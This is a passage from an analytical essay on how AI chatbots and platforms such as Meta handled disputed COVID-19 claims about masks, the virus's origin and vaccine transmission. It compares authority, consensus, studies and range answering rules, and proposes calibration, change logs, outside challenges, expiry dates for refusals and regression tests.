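| Vaccinated people cannot transmit | 6.0 (no test) | 0.6 (no test) | 6.6 |
| Vaccinated people can readily transmit | 1.0 (test) | 1.0 (test) | 2.0 |
| There is a 30 per cent chance that they can | 1.0 (test) | 0.6 (no test) | 1.6 |

Giving the probability works best because only the person with something serious at stake then takes the precaution, whereas either flat answer would lead both people to make the same choice.

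The advantage disappears if the probability is badly wrong. If the chatbot said 3 per cent, the grandson would expect to lose only 0.6 units by skipping the test, so he would skip it, and the total would again be 6.6. People may also misread a small probability as an endorsement. For a claim such as the bleach cure, a number adds nothing useful, and the chatbot should answer "no, it is poisonous".

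A precise number can convey too much confidence. Evans and colleagues point out that a speaker who claims to have weighed everything and arrived at exactly 72 per cent is telling listeners they need not look further. An answer about masks in March 2020 should have included a rough probability and a warning that one good trial could change it.

They suggest a rule for questions that evaluators cannot settle. A developer or regulator would penalise overconfident statements on either side but allow cautious ones, and could require a system that departs from the consensus to state it. Under this rule, a chatbot could have said in March 2020 that masks probably help somewhat, as long as it added that health authorities disagreed. It could not have said with certainty that masks work or that they don't.

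Evans and colleagues foresee that developers might respond by putting caveats on everything. They expect this to irritate users, who would then choose systems with fewer caveats. User choice may limit excessive caveats on ordinary questions, but users who dislike caveats may also prefer a confident answer where the evidence does not support one.

The main objection to any loosening of AI deference is false balance. *Here's Your Evidence* (Efstratiou, Efstratiou and colleagues, 2024) shows how badly public discussion can misrepresent research. It compared about 25,000 COVID-19 preprints, papers posted before peer review, with 1.24 million tweets that mentioned them. Across topics, views against the consensus had 2 to 10 times the share of tweets that they had of papers. If 5 per cent of papers opposed a measure, for example, a ratio of 4 would mean that 20 per cent of tweets shared such papers.

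Their method is biased too, because they classed papers by whether the findings supported official guidance and assumed that consensus was a reasonable proxy for truth. Counting papers also gives a weak study the same weight as a strong one. Even so, a gap that large is a good reason not to let a chatbot judge scientific opinion by what people post.

A chatbot that gave a laboratory accident and an animal origin equal standing would misreport what experts think, and so would one that called an accident debunked. Both errors, false balance and false certainty, are failures of calibration, and a chatbot can avoid them by giving each view the weight that the research supports. Binding it to one official answer prevents false balance but makes false certainty more likely. For open questions, developers therefore have a better alternative to deference in calibration, although it works only as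 well as their models estimate probabilities. For settled questions, the two approaches give almost the same answers.

### One global rule or many local ones

Somebody still has to decide which questions are open and which answers are too dangerous to give. Meta wanted one set of COVID-19 rules worldwide. It told the Oversight Board that with local rules, users would not know which rule applied to a post that crossed a border, and moderators covering several countries would apply one country's rule in another. It also said local rules would need a longer policy and a system it did not have.

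The Oversight Board accepted that these concerns might be justified, but thought a regional approach would better establish the link between a false claim and physical harm. By February 2023 fewer than 5 per cent of people in Papua New Guinea and Haiti had completed a first course of vaccination. A false claim about vaccines could do more harm there than in a country where nearly everyone had already decided whether to be vaccinated. The Board said Meta's refusal to consider local rules had frustrated its efforts to reconcile its members' views, and asked the company to study whether local enforcement was feasible.

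The error-cost calculation helps to separate what should vary by place from what should not. The values of *D* and *C* vary because they depend on hospitals, vaccination and what other information people have, but *q* is mostly the same everywhere. It makes sense to vary warnings, emphasis and practical advice, as well as statements about local facts such as which variant is spreading. Whether the virus came from an animal has the same answer in Malaysia as in France, so statements about its origin should not vary.

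Meta's practical objections are weaker for chatbots. A chatbot's answer goes to one person, whose country the company can often infer, and spreads only if that person copies it. But if answers can vary by country, governments can demand their own versions. A government that finds a laboratory origin embarrassing could ask for an answer that omits it and describe the request as respect for local norms.

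### Who rules on harm

One compromise is to let each country or user choose how a chatbot handles disputed claims, except where an answer would cause serious harm. But whoever decides what counts as serious harm could define it so broadly that countries and users would have nothing left to choose.

Such rulings can also reverse. In February 2020 American officials believed that public demand for masks endangered health workers. A chatbot with a harm exception could have declined to say that masks might help, in case people bought them. By June 2022 health experts were advising Meta that denying the value of masks put people at risk, and the same exception could have kept the chatbot from saying that masks don't help. There were reasons for concern both times, but a ruling about harm was not evidence of whether masks worked.

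Meta relied on health authorities to decide both whether a claim was false and whether it was harmful, so a mistake about one could easily lead to a mistake about the other. A developer could separate the two questions by having its AI answer the factual one honestly and address the harm in its advice. In February 2020, that might have meant saying that masks probably help a little, that nobody had tested them against this virus, and that hospitals were running short of medical masks and needed them. This would have addressed the officials' concern without making claims the evidence did not support.

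Evans and colleagues worry about political capture of whichever body judges AI answers. A government might appoint sympathetic judges, whose early verdicts then become precedents. If the body later relies on AI systems that passed its tests, the original bias could last for years. Evans and colleagues see a warning sign if an AI system is forbidden to express some opinion, however many caveats it adds. They also want evaluators to reconsider verdicts as evidence changes and, where possible, to reverse a penalty if the penalised statement turns out to be true.

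They tentatively favour having several evaluating bodies, at least at first, but note that this makes it more likely that somebody captures one of them. The danger depends on how the bodies' verdicts are combined. If each of three bodies independently has a 10 per cent chance of capture, the chance that at least one is captured is 27 per cent, but the chance that two or more are is under 3 per cent. Three bodies are therefore safer than one if suppressing an answer takes a majority, and more dangerous if any single body can do it. For example, the CDC's change of position on autism in 2025 would not have won a majority on a panel with WHO and the American Academy of Pediatrics. The calculation assumes that the bodies fail independently, and health agencies that take advice from one another may not.

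## A retrospective test: four answering rules applied to the three claims

A developer can give an AI system any of four rules for answering a disputed question:

- the authority rule: repeat what a named public body says;
- the consensus rule: report what most experts think;
- the studies rule: weigh the published research and answer from it;
- the range rule: report how expert views are spread, with the date and the reasons on each side.

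The four rules would have led to much the same answer about masks, the origin of the virus or vaccine transmission on some dates during the pandemic, and to conflicting answers on others.

### Questions, dates and hindsight

Each claim gets one question, worded the same way at every date. Do masks worn by the public reduce the spread of COVID-19? Did the virus first reach people through a research-related accident? Are vaccinated people less likely to pass the virus on?

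The dates are 15 April 2020, 15 February 2021, 15 December 2021 and the latest date with useful evidence. The first three are ten months apart because even spacing makes it harder to pick dates that make a particular rule look bad.

A difference of a few days would still change some answers. On 2 April 2020, a system tied to the CDC would have advised healthy people against masks, and two days later it would have recommended them. On 30 March 2021, the same system could have answered that vaccinated people do not carry the virus, and three days later it would have answered that the evidence was unclear.

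Hindsight also affects the answers themselves. They use only what was public on each date, but the right studies from 2020 are easier to pick out for someone who knows what later studies found. This inflates the results of the studies rule and the range rule most, since the authority rule only requires copying a statement.

Asking a current model to answer as if it were April 2020 would not solve the problem. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 721 multiple-choice questions about changes in clinical guidelines. Models were 25 to 54 per cent as accurate on questions about the older guideline as on questions about the newer one.

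The researchers also asked models, for every year from 2000 to 2026, whether they agreed with the old recommendation and with the new one. A model with accurate information about the history would switch its agreement from the old recommendation to the new one in the year of the update. GPT-5 did this in 3.6 per cent of cases, apparently 2 out of 55, and in 78 per cent its answers followed no coherent pattern. Newer models may do better, but a fair experiment would still have to prevent later knowledge from affecting the answers. The table therefore gives the answers each rule requires, not answers from a model.

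### The answers

| Question and date | Authority rule | Consensus rule | Studies rule | Range rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks, April 2020 | WHO: no evidence for healthy people. CDC: wear a cloth covering | No clear consensus | Probably some benefit, untested against this virus | Agencies disagree, and nobody has finished a trial |
| Masks, February 2021 | WHO and CDC recommend them | Yes | Probably, though the one trial is inconclusive | Most experts say yes, but the size of the benefit is unknown |
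| Masks, December 2021 | CDC recommends them indoors | Yes | Surgical masks probably, cloth unclear | Most say yes, with more doubt about cloth |
| Masks, latest | CDC (2022): respirators protect most, loose cloth least | Probably | Surgical masks probably help somewhat | Some benefit is likely, and experts dispute how much |
| Accident, April 2020 | Head of the US National Institutes of Health: natural origin | No | Engineering unlikely, accident possible | Prominent scientists say no, but nobody has surveyed the field |
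| Accident, February 2021 | WHO's team in Wuhan: very unlikely | No | Animal more likely, accident possible | As in 2020, and outsiders lack the laboratory's records |
| Accident, December 2021 | US agencies disagree | Probably not | Animal more likely, accident possible | Four US agencies lean towards an animal and one towards a laboratory |
| Accident, latest | WHO's advisers: animal best supported. White House: laboratory | Probably not | Animal more likely, accident possible | Experts surveyed in 2024 gave an accident 21 per cent on average |
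| Vaccines, April 2020 | No vaccine yet | No vaccine yet | No vaccine yet | No vaccine yet |
| Vaccines, February 2021 | CDC: not yet known | Unsettled | Probably, by an unknown amount | Some effect is likely, but the trials did not track contacts |
| Vaccines, December 2021 | CDC: vaccinated people can spread the virus | Yes | Yes for Delta, unknown for Omicron | Yes for Delta, with protection fading and Omicron data still to come |
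| Vaccines, early 2022 | CDC: vaccinated people can spread the virus | Yes, but by less | A third dose modestly reduces the spread of Omicron | The effect depends on the variant and the time since the last dose |

Most entries under the consensus rule are reconstructed from what prominent experts and health bodies published, because hardly anyone surveyed experts on these exact questions.

### When authorities disagree

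The authority rule did worst on masks in April 2020, because its answer depended on which authority the developer had named. CDC's *Recommendation Regarding the Use of Cloth Face Coverings* came out three days before WHO repeated that it had no evidence for masking healthy people. Even the WHO guidance alone could support two answers. Full Fact's *Do face masks protect against the new coronavirus?* (2020) quotes it as calling a medical mask "one of the prevention measures".

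Naming each user's own health agency would not have helped much. *Online National Health Agency Mask Guidance for the Public in Light of COVID-19* compared the advice in places with many early cases and found little consistency. At the end of March, Austria was the only one outside Asia and the Middle East that recommended public masking. Bulgaria, Czechia, Slovakia and Lithuania recommended it too by 1 April, according to *Using face masks in the community*, a report from the European Union's disease agency, ECDC. Public Health England still did not recommend it on 9 April. A chatbot following this version of the rule would have told a user in Vienna to wear a mask and a user in London that there was no need to.

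The authority rule can also turn a request into a factual claim. *Mask Wearing as Cultural Behavior* notes that early US advice on masks was partly meant to save them for hospitals, but a chatbot following this rule would have repeated that advice as an answer about whether masks work.

In December 2021, the CDC's statement on vaccines was true but did not quite answer the question of whether vaccinated people are *less likely* to pass on the virus.

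### When nobody has measured the agreement

The consensus rule failed on the origin of the virus in April 2020. The apparent consensus came mainly from the *Lancet* letter and the "Proximal origin" paper, which together had at most 32 signatories and authors, and nobody had surveyed the wider field. The 2024 survey shows that experts can be more doubtful than their field's best-known statements suggest, though it doesn't show what they thought in 2020.

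Surveys can mislead too. In late May 2020 *The New York Times* asked 511 epidemiologists when they expected to resume everyday activities. According to Becker's Hospital Review, 52 per cent expected to wait a year or more before they stopped routinely wearing a face covering. The question was about the respondents' own plans, but a developer could mistake the answers for expert support for masks. Advisory Board (2020), a health-care research company, reports that 301 epidemiologists objected in a letter that the answer options were based only on calendar time. Respondents whose plans depended on infection rates had no good way to say so.

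A year later the newspaper's informal survey conflicted with official advice. On 13 May 2021 federal officials said that fully vaccinated Americans could go without masks in most places. The Japan Times (2021) reported that 80 per cent of the epidemiologists surveyed in the two weeks before had said people would need masks in indoor public spaces for at least another year. That figure partly reflects concern about unvaccinated people, but 88 per cent thought even vaccinated people needed masks in large outdoor crowds.

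On that day the authority rule and the consensus rule would have led to opposite advice. The survey does not prove the officials wrong, since respondents were partly judging how careful people should be. A chatbot should have reported the disagreement and said it was mostly about acceptable risk.

### When studies are few or easy to misread

In February 2021, a system using the studies rule would have found one finished randomised trial of masks against COVID-19, the Danish one. If it ranked trials above all other evidence, it could easily have concluded that masks do not work, because the trial found no significant difference.

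The trial justified only a small change of mind. Suppose someone thought it 70 per cent likely that masks cut the wearer's risk by a fifth, and 30 per cent likely that they did nothing. With about 2,400 people in each group and an infection risk of about 2 per cent, a trial would find no significant difference about 81 per cent of the time if masks cut the risk by a fifth, and 95 per cent of the time if they did nothing. These figures are so close that the result should lower the person's confidence that masks work only from 70 to about 67 per cent.

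By December 2021 there were many more studies of vaccines, but a model could easily have mistaken a finding about how infectious patients were for one about vaccination's overall effect on transmission. The studies rule therefore depends on how well the model understands what each study compared, and mistakes can be hard to spot because the answer cites real research.

### When someone needs an instruction

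If a bus driver had asked in April 2020 whether to wear a mask, an AI following the range rule would have answered that agencies disagreed and that nobody had finished a trial. That answer would have been accurate, but the driver would still have had to decide before the next shift.

The CDC's page of 3 April was better in some respects. It gave a plain instruction, called it an additional, voluntary measure, carried a review date and listed seven recent studies. But those studies were about how the virus spreads, often from people without symptoms. None tested a mask, and the page did not mention this.

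The system would have answered better by telling the driver to wear a cloth covering, which cost almost nothing, and then explaining the doubts. The range rule works for practical questions only if the system adds a recommendation and separates it from the evidence.

Even plain advice can confuse people if it contradicts last month's advice. According to Live Science's *Everyone should wear face 'masks' in public, CDC now recommends*, the US Surgeon General admitted on the day of the CDC's announcement that the government's guidance had been confusing. President Trump said he would not wear a mask himself. A chatbot cannot prevent such mixed messages, but it can say when the advice changed and why.

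### Dates, logs and challenges

Even a well-designed answer goes out of date. AI developers could adapt four practices that the Oversight Board recommended to Meta, with little success: scheduling reviews, keeping a public change log, consulting dissenting experts and giving outsiders a way to challenge an assessment.

Setting a review date for every open question in an answer key would help, but a fixed schedule can be too slow. WHO replaced its April 2020 mask advice after two months, so developers who reviewed answers every six months could have missed the change until autumn. Developers also need to recheck an answer whenever one of its main sources changes.

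Answers should also carry dates. WHO's June 2020 mask guidance is a good model for a change log because it opened with a list of the main differences from the April version. A chatbot writes each answer afresh, so its developer cannot keep one for every answer. But the developer could publish a fixed set of disputed questions with the answer it expects to each, and record whether a change came from new evidence, a change in the world, an earlier overstatement or an overly broad rule. OpenAI already dates its Model Spec and publishes release notes, but those record changes to rules and models, not to answers about particular claims.

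The Oversight Board also wanted Meta to summarise the basis for each decision and disclose any government role in it. For a chatbot, this means naming the source and saying whether it is an official position, a survey of experts or a study.

An answer can name a source without following it. Guan and colleagues describe a case in which a model found the correct guideline but still answered wrongly, which they blame mainly on conflicting documents from a web search. Search tools had mixed effects. One raised GPT-5's accuracy from 79.7 to 85.3 per cent on current guidelines and from 37.7 to 51.9 per cent on superseded ones. Another raised its accuracy on superseded guidelines by less and lowered its accuracy on current ones to 76.6 per cent.

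Consulting more experts is not enough if none of them can change the answer. Meta consulted more than 180 experts while developing its COVID-19 policy, but it relied only on health authorities to decide which claims were false. A developer could ask a qualified sceptic to review each disputed entry in an answer key and require the person who wrote the entry to respond to any objections.

The Board suggested that Meta invite public comments on individual claims through a link on its help page. Meta replied that it already gathered feedback from representative sources and that an open process would take more resources. It also refused to send appeals against a fact-check to a different fact-checker, because fact-checkers were scarce and had viral posts to review.

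Cost is a weaker objection if the developer accepts challenges only to its answers on a published set of questions. Someone who did not write the original answer should decide each challenge. Organised campaigns would probably flood the system, so the reviewer should weigh new evidence, not the number of complaints.

### Expiry dates for refusals

The Board argued that exceptional measures must be temporary. A developer could apply this principle by setting an expiry date on any instruction that stops a model from discussing a disputed claim, and requiring reasons for any renewal.

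Facebook's ban on the man-made claim lasted 107 days. Under a 90-day limit, someone would have had to justify renewing it on 9 May 2021, so the limit would have shortened the ban by 17 days at most. The limit would have mattered more at YouTube, which kept its last COVID-19 rules for about a year and a half after WHO ended the emergency and would have had to justify them about six more times in that period.

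Once a refusal expires, the model should give an answer that includes its date and the main doubts. Refusals that prevent serious harm from a settled falsehood, such as refusing to recommend drinking bleach, do not need an expiry date. Cases are harder when the claim is unsettled and the possible harm is large, but a short time limit is safer than none because someone then has to review the evidence again.

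### Testing after guidance changes

Software developers use regression tests, which rerun old checks after a change to see whether it broke anything. After WHO changed its mask advice in June 2020, a regression test for a chatbot would have included a question whose answer should change, such as whether WHO wanted governments to encourage public masking. It would also have included a question whose answer should stay the same, such as whether bleach cures COVID-19, and one about what WHO had advised in April.

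ChronoEvo, Zeng and colleagues' collection of guideline changes, comes close to this. It is designed to test models given no guideline text, only the old recommendation, or both the old recommendation and the updated evidence. A developer could use the same design to tell whether a model lacks the new advice or has it and misapplies it. Where one recommendation had replaced another, as with WHO's advice on public masking, Qwen3-4B recognised 94.5 per cent of the changes but fully applied only 41.1 per cent.

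A test that updates automatically to match official pages could do harm. When the CDC revised its page on vaccines and autism in November 2025 without a new study, such a test would have marked the old, well-supported answer wrong. Someone has to work out why the guidance changed before deciding which answer counts as correct.

Neither Guan's team nor Zeng's tested whether a public log, a route for outside challenges or an expiry date improves a chatbot's answers. Developers may have tried these measures privately or under other names, so they are unproven but not necessarily untried. A company could test expiry dates by applying them to a random half of its temporary refusals and measuring how long outdated refusals last in each half.
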